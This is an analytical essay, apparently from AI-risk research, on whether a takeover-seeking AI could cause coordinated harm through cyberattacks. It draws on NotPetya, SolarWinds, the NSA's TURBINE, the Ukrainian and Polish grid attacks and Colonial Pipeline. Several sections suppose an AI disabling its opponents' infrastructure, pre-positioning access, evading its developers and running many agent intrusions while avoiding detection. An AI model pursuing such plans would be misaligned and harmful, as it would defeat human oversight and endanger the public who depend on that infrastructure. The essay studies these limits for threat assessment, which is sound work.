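Deloitte and IBM supplied about 10,000 people to help Maersk recover, and used their own networks to send the new software to its offices around the world. For four weeks, port authorities let containers through without customs clearance and accepted the paperwork later. Maersk could also restore from its mainframes, Linux computers and main data storage, which NotPetya had not affected.

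### Whether destruction makes control unnecessary

NotPetya seems to make the distinction between access and control irrelevant, because its makers did not need to direct half a million computers. An attacker who only wants destruction can skip coordination, so a hostile AI might erase every machine it could reach. The strength of this objection depends on which of the four aims the attacker is pursuing.

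It is right about damage if the attacker does not care who suffers. NotPetya's makers needed few operators and little understanding of their victims, and the victims' staff mattered mainly afterwards, when they repaired the damage.

An attacker who wants to spare some machines needs to know more about them than one who attacks every machine. An identical instruction can include a simple test. The first version of Conficker, for example, spared machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, perhaps because its makers wanted to avoid breaking local law. A similar test for Russian keyboards in NotPetya might have protected Rosneft, but it would also have protected Ukrainian companies whose staff typed in Russian. No such test can identify the computers that keep a particular power station running. Attackers can choose their victims individually, as the SolarWinds intruders did, but they need people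 or agents to do it.

An AI that planned to disable its opponents' machines and keep its own supplies running would have to know which machines were its opponents' and what its own supplies depended on. A worm that shut down shipping could leave the AI's data centres without spare parts. The objection is stronger if the AI had prepared an isolated base that could run without outside help, but building such a base would itself be a large project.

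The objection is only partly right about theft. An attacker can order every machine to copy its files, but the files have to come back through a channel that defenders can sometimes close, as the Working Group showed.

To coerce a victim, an attacker must be able to stop the harm as well as start it. Ordinary ransomware gangs keep the decryption keys, but NotPetya's makers had no way to restore files in return for payment. Maschmeyer points out that the damage also didn't cause the Ukrainian government to abandon its pro-European policy. Destruction can still make a later threat more believable if the attacker can show that it will hold back when the victim complies.

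The objection fails almost completely when the attacker wants to run a system for its own ends, because it can't use a computer whose data is unreadable. Identical instructions can put many machines to simple uses, as when the Conficker botnet was briefly rented out, but they can't keep a port or a power station working.

### How long the damage lasts

Maersk's recovery suggests that erasing data, even on a huge scale, disables an organisation for only days or weeks. NotPetya did not damage the computers, and the staff still knew how to do their jobs. But some of the harm may be permanent, since a patient who needs surgery cannot always wait a week for the hospital's computers to work again.

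A country hit by a wider attack could need much longer than Maersk's ten days to recover, because everyone who helped Maersk was outside the attack or had survived it. If a worm had disabled Deloitte, IBM, Microsoft and the port authorities on the same day, Maersk would have had to compete with them for the few working systems and the people who could repair them. Maersk was also lucky that one domain controller survived, although Banks's estimate implies that losing it would have delayed the recovery by about a month rather than prevented it.

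To keep its victims disabled, an attacker would have to attack them again as they rebuilt. Repeating the same attack would become harder, because owners fix the flaws and change how their networks work. For example, when BadRabbit reached Maersk, it infected only one computer. An AI that could keep finding new flaws might still attack repeatedly, but it would need to keep track of what each victim had changed, so operational bandwidth would matter again.

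Alternatively, a few weeks of disruption might be enough if the attacker used them to do something else, such as seize territory or move money. The attacker would then have to time the two operations together, which is a form of coordinated control. NotPetya doesn't show whether this would work, because Maschmeyer found no evidence that Russia timed it to support any military or diplomatic move.

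## SolarWinds and the NSA's TURBINE programme: how many intrusions human operators can run

NotPetya needed no further work from its makers once they had released it. Spies have much more to do after they break in, because every network holds different files and a careless step can alert the network's owner, so operational bandwidth matters much more to them. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, intruders had a possible way into thousands of organisations but are known to have gone further in only about a hundred. In 2009, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had already identified its human operators as an obstacle to large-scale hacking, and it built a system called TURBINE to take over part of their work.

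### How the SolarWinds intruders chose their victims

SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to manage their networks. The intruders, whom the US government described as likely Russian, broke into the company and hid a backdoor in an update. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), the security official Anne Neuberger said that, as of 17 February 2021, roughly 18,000 organisations had downloaded the update and the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. An opening statement from the House Oversight Committee Democrats gives almost the same numbers. There was therefore about one known follow-on intrusion for every 165 downloads.

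Neither figure is exact. Some customers may have downloaded the update without installing it, which would have given the intruders no working foothold. Neuberger warned that investigators might find more victims, partly because many of the compromised companies make technology that other organisations use. But even five times as many organisations in which the intruders went further would be only about 3 per cent of those that downloaded the update.

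Microsoft reconstructed the operation from infected machines. The backdoor went out in late March 2020 and stayed inactive for at least two weeks on each machine. On most machines it then contacted the intruders' servers, but nothing significant followed. Microsoft estimates that the operators spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools for them, and began working by hand inside the chosen networks as early as May. They installed a second program there, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine. In June they removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' own systems, so new updates no longer carried it.

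The operators prepared a separate copy of the second program for every machine, with its own file name and server address, so that a defender who found one copy could not use it to search for the others. Microsoft calls this "an incredible effort" that other intruders normally do not make. The operators also made the second program start separately from the backdoor, so that a victim who found the program would not necessarily learn how it had arrived.

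### Labour, stealth and lack of interest

The operators may have stopped at about a hundred victims because they had no time for more, because more would have increased the risk of discovery, or because the other organisations did not interest them.

Lack of interest probably explains most of the gap. The intruders tampered with software that all kinds of organisations used, and a foreign intelligence service has little reason to read the email of most of them. Neuberger noted that several of the compromised agencies were of high interest to a foreign government. Microsoft suggests that the operators removed the backdoor in June because they had enough interesting targets by then. However, they would also have had reason to remove it if they were too busy to handle new victims or were worried about discovery.

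There is better direct evidence for stealth. Every copy of the update contained the same backdoor, so one alert victim could expose the whole campaign, and each extra intrusion gave another organisation a chance to notice. Stealth also left the operators less time for other intrusions, because they had to prepare a separate set of tools for every machine.

The evidence that labour was the limit is mostly indirect. Neuberger thought the operation took months to plan and carry out. Microsoft found that the operators installed the second program only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Universal Time, which looks like the working day of a human team, although they may have picked those hours to blend in with office traffic. Neither gave the number of operators. With twice as many, the intruders might have explored some more networks, or the same ones more thoroughly, but they seem very unlikely to have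 wanted to explore all 18,000.

### Operational bandwidth as a calculation

Let W be the number of operators, H the hours each works in a week, and a the hours of attention that one intrusion needs in a week. The number of intrusions they can run at once is then

B = W × H / a.

If each intrusion needs four hours of attention a week, an operator who works 40 hours can run ten, and 50 operators can run 500. An attacker can raise B, the number of intrusions it can run, by adding operators or by reducing a, the attention each intrusion needs. When every compromised computer gets the same instruction, a is almost zero. The SolarWinds operators chose to spend a lot of attention on each intrusion to avoid detection.

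Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked figures on GENIE, the project under which the agency broke into foreign computers and left implants, hidden programs that keep access open. The Atlantic Council's *US Spy Agencies Mounted 231 Offensive Cyber-Operations in 2011, Documents Show*, which reprints parts of a Washington Post article, reports that GENIE had active implants on 68,975 machines in 2011 but made full use of only 8,448, or about 12 per cent. The Post attributes the limit to the need for people to take remote control of each machine.

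GENIE had 1,566 civilian and military positions in 2011, according to its budget request for 2013, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Computer Network Operations GENIE*. (The Post's figure of 1,870 is the number requested for 2013.) The budget lines add up to 866 positions in operations and 700 in building tools and infrastructure. There were about ten fully used machines for each position in operations, which allows about four hours of staff time a week for each machine. The real number of machines per operator was higher, because some operations staff did other work, but several machines may have belonged to one intrusion. The 700 other positions show that an attacker also needs people to build and maintain the tools.

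A shortage of operators may not be the only reason most implants were idle. Spies also keep some access in reserve and lose interest in some targets. The budget's goal for 2013 was to have 750 to 800 accesses cited in intelligence reports, out of 9,000 to 10,000 active ones, or about one in twelve. More operators might therefore mostly have produced more material that nobody reported.

### What TURBINE was meant to automate

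Labour matters more in the NSA's own account. The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware*, published in 2014 and based on Snowden's files, quotes an August 2009 presentation that calls scale one of the greatest challenges for the agency's hacking. "Human 'drivers' limit ability for large-scale exploitation", the presentation states, because people tend to work within their own environment and miss the bigger picture.

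The leaked documents give the following numbers of implants.

| Year | Implants in place | In full or active use |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 100 to 150 | Unknown |
| 2008 | 21,252 | Unknown |
| 2011 | 68,975 | 8,448 |
| 2013 (target) | 85,000 to 96,000 | 9,000 to 10,000 |
| TURBINE's design | Potentially millions | Unknown |

TURBINE was supposed to control implants in groups instead of one at a time. According to the slide that The Intercept (2014) published, a component called the Expert System would select the tools for an implant, apply rules for their use and send instructions to the command and control system, which would carry them out on the right set of implants. TURBINE would also configure implants and collect data from them, tasks people had previously done by hand.

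An operator could then ask for everything about an application without knowing where it kept its files on each machine. In the earlier formula for fitted instructions, F + cK, grouping reduces K, the number of different systems somebody has to understand. This works well for stealing data, because the same application stores its files in much the same way on thousands of computers. Rules written for an application help much less in working out what a particular factory does.

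TURBINE also automated work that people were too slow to do. People still chose the targets, but when the NSA's sensors detected a target visiting a suitable website, they could alert TURBINE, which tried to infect the target's computer within a fraction of a second.

Operators also saved effort by picking victims whose computers led to many others. In an internal post titled "I hunt sys admins", an NSA employee described breaking into the computers of system administrators at foreign phone and internet companies. One administrator's computer could give access to the communications of everyone who used the company's network, including government officials, so counting intrusions underestimates how many people operators can spy on when they choose targets well.

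### What is not known about TURBINE's results

The Intercept reports that TURBINE had been running "in some capacity" since at least July 2010, and that the NSA later sought $67.6 million for a wider programme, partly to pay for more automation. After the story appeared, the NSA denied that it had infected millions of computers. The Intercept (2014) replied that it had described that number only as the aim given in the documents. The NSA declined to answer further questions. Nobody outside the agency and its partners knows how many implants TURBINE came to control, how many decisions it made without a person, or how many of those decisions were wrong. Matt Blaze, a cryptography expert, asked how anyone could know that TURBINE was targeting only the people the NSA intended.

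The 2013 budget is weak evidence that, after more than two years of TURBINE, planners did not expect each employee to handle many more machines. If "active accesses" means the same as the Post's "full use", they expected to use about 10 or 11 per cent of their implants, slightly less than in 2011. They also wanted 1,093 positions in operations, up from 866, which works out at eight or nine active machines per position, compared with ten. However, some of the new staff were for physical break-ins, and budget targets may be cautious. In the same document, the agency asked for training for more operators and for automation to reduce manual work, so it was still trying to raise both W and B.

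### An illustrative calculation: 18,000 footholds

AI agents could relieve the shortage of operators more directly than TURBINE, because an agent can make decisions for which nobody has written a rule. The following example illustrates how large the difference could be, but its figures of 40 hours and 10,000 agents are assumptions.

Suppose that the SolarWinds update gave the attackers a foothold in each of the 18,000 organisations that downloaded it, and that a skilled person needs 40 hours to explore each network and copy whatever is valuable.

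- 18,000 footholds × 40 hours = 720,000 hours.
- 720,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = 360 person-years.
- 720,000 hours ÷ 10,000 agents = 72 hours, if the agents work at human speed without breaks.

At 40 hours each, 18,000 intrusions would take a team of 50 people more than seven years. At a large agency, 866 people could do the work in five months if all of them were skilled operators and did nothing else. At the same rate, the 109 known victims would take 4,360 hours, which four people could manage between May and November 2020, the months in which Microsoft saw malicious activity. The real intrusions probably took much longer than 40 hours each, given the care the operators took. At 400 hours each, 18,000 intrusions would take 3,600 person-years, or 30 days for the 10,000 agents, so the agents could supply the labour even if the 40-hour assumption is ten times too low.

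The 72-hour figure also depends on agents dividing the work perfectly. If each network needs the same agent from start to finish, the agents finish 10,000 networks after 40 hours and the other 8,000 after 80, with 2,000 agents idle in the second round.

### Waits, errors and detection

Most of this work can run in parallel. An agent exploring a bank's network does not need to wait for one exploring a university's, and thousands of agents can sort victims or read stolen documents at the same time. Steps within one network depend on each other much more. An intruder has to find a password before using it, and often has to reach one machine to learn that the next exists, so forty agents could not finish a 40-hour intrusion in one hour.

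The SolarWinds operators sometimes set up their second program and then waited for the victim's machine to start an ordinary Windows process that would launch it. In other cases they waited for the machine to restart. An agent can work on another network in the meantime, so these waits delay the finish without adding work. If every backdoor stayed inactive for two weeks, as the SolarWinds backdoor did in 2020, the 10,000 agents would finish after 17 days instead of three.

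Failed attempts would add fairly little time. If a fifth of the attempts failed and the agents restarted them from the beginning, with the same failure rate each time, the total would rise to 900,000 hours, or 90 hours each for 10,000 agents. Agents that tend to fail at one of the many steps, as measured in tests on cyber ranges, would need more attempts. If attackers kept some decisions for themselves, as they did in some AI-run campaigns, the shortage of people would return. If an agent wrongly reports that a network holds nothing of value and nobody notices, the error adds no hours, but the attacker misses whatever was there.

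Detection is a much bigger problem, because one victim's discovery can end the operation for everyone. Suppose each intrusion has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that exposes the backdoor, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 109 intrusions has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding any alarm. With 18,000, the attacker should expect 18 alarms and has practically no chance of avoiding them all. If agents were ten times as careful, with a one in 10,000 chance each time, the attacker would still have only about a 17 per cent chance of avoiding any alarm. A spy therefore has good reason to leave most footholds alone even if labour costs nothing.

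Agents could reduce the risk by preparing different tools for each machine, without taking up a person's time. They could also let alarms go off and try to finish before anyone responded. In February 2021, about two months into the public investigation, Neuberger still expected it to take several more months to understand the intrusion. A thief who needed only three days might well get away with most of the files. But defenders can act before they understand everything. SolarWinds could warn its customers to disconnect the software. Most of the machines Microsoft examined made first contact through the same domain name, which defenders could try to block, as the Conficker Working Group had done. Agents that moved fast would also give up the months of undetected access that the SolarWinds intruders evidently wanted.

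### Why 18,000 intrusions are not one operation

A thief may only need to complete the separate intrusions, because files stolen from a bank are valuable whether or not the intrusion at the university succeeded. An attacker who wants the victims' systems to act together would still have to plan how to coordinate them after exploring the 18,000 networks.

An attacker might want to shut down a rival's data centres while keeping its own running. Forty hours in each network might show what equipment each company has. It might not show that the rival's backup internet connection runs through a company that also serves the attacker, if neither company has written that down. The 18,000 organisations form about 162 million pairs. Nearly all are irrelevant to the plan, but the attacker has to find the ones that matter. This work adds to the 720,000 hours, and agents cannot start much of it until they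 have explored the networks.

The attacker must also keep access to every system the plan needs until the last part is ready. If owners independently remove 1 per cent of the footholds each day and the plan needs 20 particular systems, the chance of still having all 20 is about 55 per cent after three days, but only about one in 400 after 30 days. Speed therefore helps an attacker coordinate as well as break in. An attacker who can substitute one system for another would also do much better, but would have to know which systems are interchangeable.

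The NSA's second complaint about its operators also applies to agents. Even a capable agent assigned to one network sees only that network. Ten thousand such agents could explore every foothold, but something would have to combine their findings, notice conflicts between them and change the orders when a system dropped out. TURBINE's designers gave a similar job to the Expert System, which could manage groups of implants by following rules because the implants mostly just collected data and sent it back. A central planner would have to understand far more if each system had a different role in the plan.

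## Attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish power systems: understanding what the machines do

An attacker who wants to use each system for a different part of a plan has to know what each system does. Attacks on power grids are good evidence of how hard that is, because investigators have published detailed accounts of several. In Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, and in Poland in December 2025, intruders reached the computers that control electrical equipment. The longest resulting outage lasted about six hours.

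### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine lost power because attackers remotely opened circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect part of a grid. An American team went to Ukraine and interviewed staff at the affected companies. The US government alert that followed, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), reports that the attackers struck three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, and that several people operated the breakers from outside.

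The attackers had broken in more than six months earlier, after employees opened infected Office documents, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The intruders collected passwords and used the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the control networks. Each of the three companies ran its grid with a different program, so the intruders had to learn all three. They also prepared faulty firmware, the software built into a device, for the equipment that passes orders to substations. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the intruders tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

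The attackers caused the blackout by opening the breakers themselves with the same software the companies' operators used, not with malware. Meanwhile, they loaded the faulty firmware so that nobody could close the breakers remotely, erased computers, arranged for backup power to fail in at least one company's buildings, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. This was coordinated control, though on a small scale. SANS and E-ISAC consider the long reconnaissance that made this possible a greater strength than the attackers' tools or technical skill.

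Staff switched to manual control and restored power within about six hours. Maschmeyer reports that the outage affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population and about 0.015 per cent of a day's electricity consumption. Two months later, however, ICS-CERT found that all three companies were still running under constraints.

### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation near Kyiv shut down, cutting about 200 megawatts of supply. Staff again switched to manual control and restored power within 75 minutes. Maschmeyer attributes both blackouts to Sandworm, the Russian military hacking group that later released NotPetya.

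This time the attackers installed a program, known as CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer, that sent commands to the breakers at a preset time, so they did not have to operate them by hand. Slowik (2018) reconstructed the operation from the victim's logs in *Anatomy of an Attack* and describes the program as the first publicly known malware designed to attack a power grid. The attackers were in the office network by October 2016, and possibly from January. They entered the control network at the start of December, tried one password on more than 100 machines they already knew by name, and began installing the malware around 16 December. Slowik concludes that breaking in took no especially advanced skill, but that the final effect required specialist knowledge.

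One part of the attack was a tool to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. The tool failed completely because a programming error reversed the network addresses, so its messages went to the wrong places.

Slowik later argued that this tool was central to a much more destructive plan. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, the attackers would first cut the power and erase files the operators needed for recovery. Staff would then restore the supply while the relays were out of action, and a surge could damage equipment that might take months to replace. Dragos, the industrial security company that published this analysis, calls the blackout only an initial step. The attackers had also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended.

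Slowik had to infer the plan from the tools, and he doubts that it would have worked even without the error, because other safety devices might have prevented the damage. If he is right about the aim, though, the attackers had to predict what the staff would do as well as how the equipment would behave. They needed staff to restore power manually, as staff had done to end the 2015 blackout, because this would have triggered the worst part of the attack.

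The tool failed because of a reversed address, an ordinary programming mistake that a test on two office computers could have exposed. The failure therefore doesn't show how hard it is to understand a power grid, though it is often taken that way. Because of the error, it also remains unknown whether the attackers understood the grid well enough to damage it with a tool that worked.

### Poland, December 2025

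On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar sites, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, described most of this a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

At the wind and solar sites, the attackers damaged the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and command each site. The operators lost contact with the sites, but electricity generation continued. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, though losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. It is unclear whether the attackers chose not to stop the turbines, did not know how, or ran out of time.

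The attackers did not have to study each of the thirty sites separately, because most had the same make of controller, often with the factory password still in place. They prepared one way of damaging each type of device, so K in the earlier formula, F + cK, was only a handful. They then worked through each site's devices in order of network address, at least partly automatically. The faulty firmware they loaded carried a version number that none of the sites used, so they had probably obtained the original elsewhere and prepared the faulty version in advance.

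The larger of the two plants supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders were in its network between March and July 2025 and again late in the year, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible both times. They were particularly interested in industrial control systems and stole sensitive information about the plant's operations. But the attack itself consisted mainly of sending many machines the same instruction to erase data. Security software stopped the erasure on more than 100 machines where it had already begun, and a second attempt that day also failed.

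CERT Polska did not disclose the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, until August 2026. According to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached the plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with both. They explored the plant's control network between 18 and 25 December. On 29 December they switched several controllers off and locked them with a password, which stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

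Maintenance was under way at the time, so the company first blamed its contractor's engineers. It reported the stoppage only for information, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without those attacks, this one might have passed for an accident.

The table compares the five operations. The times are rough, because the attackers destroyed many of the logs.

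| Target | Time inside before the attack | Immediate effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | More than six months | About 225,000 customers lost power | Staff restored power within about six hours |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | Two to eleven months, including about two weeks in the control network | About 200 megawatts lost | Staff restored power within 75 minutes |
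| Polish wind and solar sites, 2025 | At least three weeks at some sites | Operators lost contact with at least 30 sites | Generation continued |
| Larger Polish plant, 2025 | Possibly nine months, with a gap | Attackers began erasing data | Security software blocked most of it |
| Smaller Polish plant, 2025 | Eleven days | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Staff reloaded the controllers and supply continued |

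### From access to physical damage

An attack meant to cause a specific physical effect has roughly five stages: access, discovery, control, damage and clean-up. Attackers learn how the physical process works mostly during discovery, control and damage.

After gaining access, the attacker has to find out what each device does. A controller might run the pump that feeds water to a boiler, and a second pump might start automatically if the first one stops. Drawings often show this, but they may be out of date. Green and colleagues found that no single device in their small test plant contained all of this information.

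In the control stage, the attacker learns how the process responds to changes. Closing a valve halfway might halve the flow or barely affect it. Pressure might rise somewhere else, or an automatic system might compensate so well that nothing happens. In the damage stage, the attacker works out how to use these responses to cause the intended harm despite the safety devices and the staff. In the clean-up stage, the attacker hides the cause or makes recovery harder. The attackers in both Ukraine and Poland did this by wiping devices.

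Discovery and control can take months even for a capable team. Engineers can experiment openly on their own plant, but an intruder who changes a setting to see what happens may set off an alarm and lose access. Some conditions arise only in cold weather or during maintenance, so the intruder may have to wait to observe them. If the plant responds unexpectedly, the intruder has to return to discovery and look for the pump or safety device that caused the response.

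Attackers can skip much of this work if a crude effect is enough. The Ukrainian distributors' software already let operators open a breaker with a click, and anyone who works with electricity knows that an open breaker cuts off the current. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers only wanted to stop the turbine, so they needed to know which controllers mattered but not how the turbine would behave at half speed. Even so, they failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, which CERT Polska attributes to incomplete reconnaissance.

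### How much of the knowledge software can collect

The attackers needed the least knowledge at the wind and solar sites. To ruin a controller, they had to know its model and how to log in, but nothing about the wind farm it belonged to. To stop the turbine, they had to spend a week exploring inside one plant. To black out parts of three Ukrainian regions, they had to learn three control programs and several ways to delay repairs. The suspected plan for Kyiv required the most knowledge, because it depended on how protective relays, high-voltage equipment and control-room staff would interact during a restart.

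Software already collected some of this knowledge in 2016. CRASHOVERRIDE had separate components for four of the protocols that grid equipment uses to communicate. Some components needed a list of targets from the attackers. Others could search for compatible equipment, list its switches and operate all of them. Slowik describes one of these searches as blunt and exceptionally noisy, so a company that monitored its control network could have noticed it.

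Such a search is useful to an attacker who wants to open every breaker, but it doesn't reveal which breaker supplies a hospital or an AI's own data centre. The components can be reused only where grids use the same protocols. Two of the four protocols are common in Europe and parts of Asia, while North American companies mostly use a different one. An attacker can therefore build a component once and use it at many sites that share a protocol, but still has to study each site to choose among its switches. Dragos, as Maschmeyer quotes it, thought the malware could cause a few days of outages at several sites but that its most damaging technique would be very difficult to use on a large scale.

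Documents contain some of the information that a tool cannot find on the network. The intruders in Poland used stolen passwords to download email and files from cloud services, and looked especially for material on control systems and the modernisation of industrial networks. In Ukraine, suppliers had published details of the equipment online. This information is the easiest to collect automatically, but it usually describes how engineers meant a plant to work, which may differ from how it actually works.

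### The subversive trilemma

The contrast between NotPetya and BadRabbit is one example of what Maschmeyer calls the "subversive trilemma", an attempt to explain why cyberattacks by states so often achieve less than people expect. Hackers, like spies, produce their effects through a system that somebody else designed and runs, and they have to do it secretly, because a victim who discovers them can shut them out. Maschmeyer argues that this creates a trade-off between three things:

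- Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects.
- Intensity combines how severe the effects are for each victim with how many victims there are.
- Control covers both the hacked system and the effects produced through it.

A faster operation leaves hackers less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and are easier to detect. More intense effects require access to more systems or more sensitive ones, which also makes discovery more likely. Hackers can gain control by studying and testing for longer, or by attacking fewer and less important targets. Maschmeyer therefore expects that improving speed, intensity or control will worsen the other two, and that improving two of them will doubly worsen the third. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was intense and carefully controlled, and took five years to develop.

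Maschmeyer tested the trade-off on five Russian operations in Ukraine, partly through interviews there. Russia was a leading cyber power attacking a much weaker country whose language and technology it knew well, so any trade-off found there should be at least as strong elsewhere. In 2014 hackers had about two months to prepare an attack on Ukraine's election commission. They disabled its computers for up to 20 hours but overlooked its backups, and the election went ahead. Maschmeyer counts 19 months of preparation for the 2015 blackout and 31 for the 2016 one, which could have been more destructive but ended sooner. NotPetya took less time to prepare than either blackout and spread out of control, but it was the only one of the five operations to give Russia a measurable strategic gain.

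The evidence about control is stronger than the evidence about speed. In 2014 the hackers missed the backups, in 2015 staff undid the hackers' work by hand, and in 2016 the hackers' tool had the wrong addresses. They were also lucky in 2015, because according to Maschmeyer all the distributors they attacked had discovered the intrusion months earlier and had not acted on it.

How long the attacks took depends on when one starts counting. For both blackouts, Maschmeyer counts from May 2014, when the hackers first sent infected emails to energy companies, so his 31 months for the second attack include all the work on the first. SANS and E-ISAC date the first operation from March 2015, and Slowik puts the second intrusion no earlier than January 2016. By those dates, each attack took less than a year, and the hackers became more ambitious without becoming much slower. Maschmeyer's count is defensible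 because what the hackers learned from the first attack helped with the second. But if experience carries over like that, attackers need to gain it only once, and the trade-off should become less severe with every operation.

The Polish attacks happened after Maschmeyer published the theory and mostly fit it. The quickest intrusion, at the smaller plant, caused a brief stoppage. The attack on 30 sites was broad but did little harm at each one. The plant where intruders may have spent nine months detected the attack and blocked it. This is only moderate support, because the theory is very flexible. Almost any failure can count as a lack of control, and a disappointing operation may simply have had a modest aim. An attack that was fast, severe and precise would be much more informative, because it would clearly count against the theory.

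Knowing who carried out the Polish attacks would also help. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and hacked routers largely matched those of a group Cisco calls Static Tundra. Rescana's *CERT Polska Report* notes that Dragos and ESET suspect Sandworm instead. If they are right, a group with ten years' experience of attacking power grids still failed to interrupt anyone's supply, which would weaken the case that experience makes the trade-off much easier.

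### Preparing years in advance

One reply to Maschmeyer is that attackers can do the slow work before they need the results. They can break into a system in peacetime, study it for years and then act within hours, so the victim experiences a sudden attack even though the whole operation is slow.

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel offers some evidence for this. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Aybars Tuncdogan, who researches information security at King's College London, asks why Iran's experienced hackers achieved so little at first. Fear of provoking the United States might explain their restraint towards American targets, but not the limited effects in Israel, since Iran and Israel were already firing missiles at each other. He argues that Iran had not prepared enough access beforehand, so its hackers had to do much of the work during the war, against defenders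 who were expecting them. Their attacks became more visible over time but still had limited effects.

The United States and Israel had spent many years building access inside Iran and got results quickly. For example, they reportedly used Iranian cameras and communications networks to locate targets. This supports the claim that preparation makes operations faster, but it is much weaker evidence that preparation makes their effects intense and well controlled. Spying through a camera needs relatively little control over the system, and conventional weapons can do the damage once somebody has found the target. The war shows that attackers can get around the trilemma by using hacked systems to gather information and other means to apply force.

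Preparation is itself difficult, because the attacker has to guess years ahead which systems will matter, then keep up with every change to them without being noticed. Tuncdogan illustrates this with a fictional team that has to reduce the output of a munitions factory. The team can't just crash a machine, because the owner would investigate and shut the team out. Some of the factory's networks have no outside connection, so the team may need a person on the inside. Elsewhere it may have to wait for the factory to install a new component that happens to have a flaw. After each step the team goes back to reconnaissance, and if someone detects the team, it may lose much of its progress.

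An AI planning a takeover might be willing to wait, but its developers could replace it or find out what it was doing in the meantime. Preparing access to thousands of plants would also raise the risk of discovery, as with the SolarWinds footholds, so Maschmeyer's point about secrecy applies even to an attacker with unlimited patience.

### Which parts AI could speed up

AI could help most with knowledge that people have already written down. If the 2015 attackers had had AI agents study the three companies' control programs at the same time, learning three programs instead of one might have added very little preparation time.

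AI could also prevent some of the attackers' mistakes. A competent programming agent would have had a good chance of catching the reversed addresses in the Kyiv attack, so that failure is weak evidence about what future attackers will be able to do. The only trace of AI that CERT Polska reported finding in the 2025 attacks was a function, probably written by a language model, in a program that erased files at the manufacturing company. The function's method looked faster than overwriting whole files but was much slower. The attackers evidently hadn't measured its speed, which an agent with a spare computer could have done in minutes.

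Testing on unfamiliar industrial equipment is much harder to speed up. An attacker who wants to know how a particular turbine will respond has four main options, and each has a serious drawback:

- Buying the same equipment takes money, space and people to install it, and it still won't reproduce the settings and wear of the real plant.
- A simulation is only as good as the information that goes into it, and it is likely to be least reliable in the extreme conditions an attacker wants to create.
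- Records of past measurements show how the plant behaves in ordinary use. The 2016 intruders worked from servers that probably held such records. But few plants have records of what happens when someone disables the safety devices and restarts everything.
- Experiments on the running plant give the best information, but they may alert the staff, and the plant responds at its own pace. A boiler takes as long to heat up for an AI as it does for a person.

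Researchers have tested AI agents on a simulated industrial plant, and attackers used AI in a 2026 campaign against Siemens controllers, but neither is the same as producing a precise effect in an unfamiliar real plant. AI agents could combine the four methods better than a human team. For instance, they could use old records to improve a simulation, then check it by making a few small changes to the plant that look like normal variation. This might reduce months of work to weeks, but probably not to hours unless the plant was a close copy of one the agents already knew.

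AI would therefore affect the three sides of Maschmeyer's trade-off unequally. It could greatly speed up preparation and give attackers better control of the computers. Their control of the physical effects would improve more slowly, because they would have to learn much of what they don't know from how the equipment and staff behave. Agents could increase intensity by supplying the labour to attack many more plants, but each extra plant would add to the risk of discovery.

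None of this protects plants from crude attacks. The intruders at the smaller Polish plant stopped a turbine after about a week of exploration, apparently without testing on similar equipment. Agents that repeated this at hundreds of plants at once could cause far more disruption than any attack so far, particularly in winter. To keep the plants stopped, however, they would have to overcome the staff's efforts to restart them. At the Polish plant, staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still in the network.

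## Colonial Pipeline: infrastructure that people stop, restart and run by hand

In May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline in the United States shut down the company's fuel pipeline because criminals had got into its office network. The pipeline system has 5,500 miles of pipe, runs from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carries about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel. The intrusion stopped it for more than five days, although investigators found no sign that the criminals had sent a command to any pump or valve. In the Ukrainian and Polish cases, by contrast, intruders switched off equipment and staff restored it.

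### Why the supervisor stopped the pipeline

The attackers used DarkSide, a criminal service that supplied ransomware to independent groups for a share of the profits. The earliest sign of them dates from 29 April, according to the *Prepared Statement* (2021) of Charles Carmakal, whose company, Mandiant, investigated the attack for Colonial. The attackers logged in with an employee's username and password through an old remote-access profile that did not require a one-time code. They then copied about 100 gigabytes of data and encrypted computers on the office network.

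Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) that an employee found the ransom note just before five in the morning on 7 May. The employee told the control centre supervisor, who ordered the whole pipeline to be shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and finished by 6:10. The supervisor did not need Blount's approval, because everyone at Colonial has the authority to stop work that seems unsafe.

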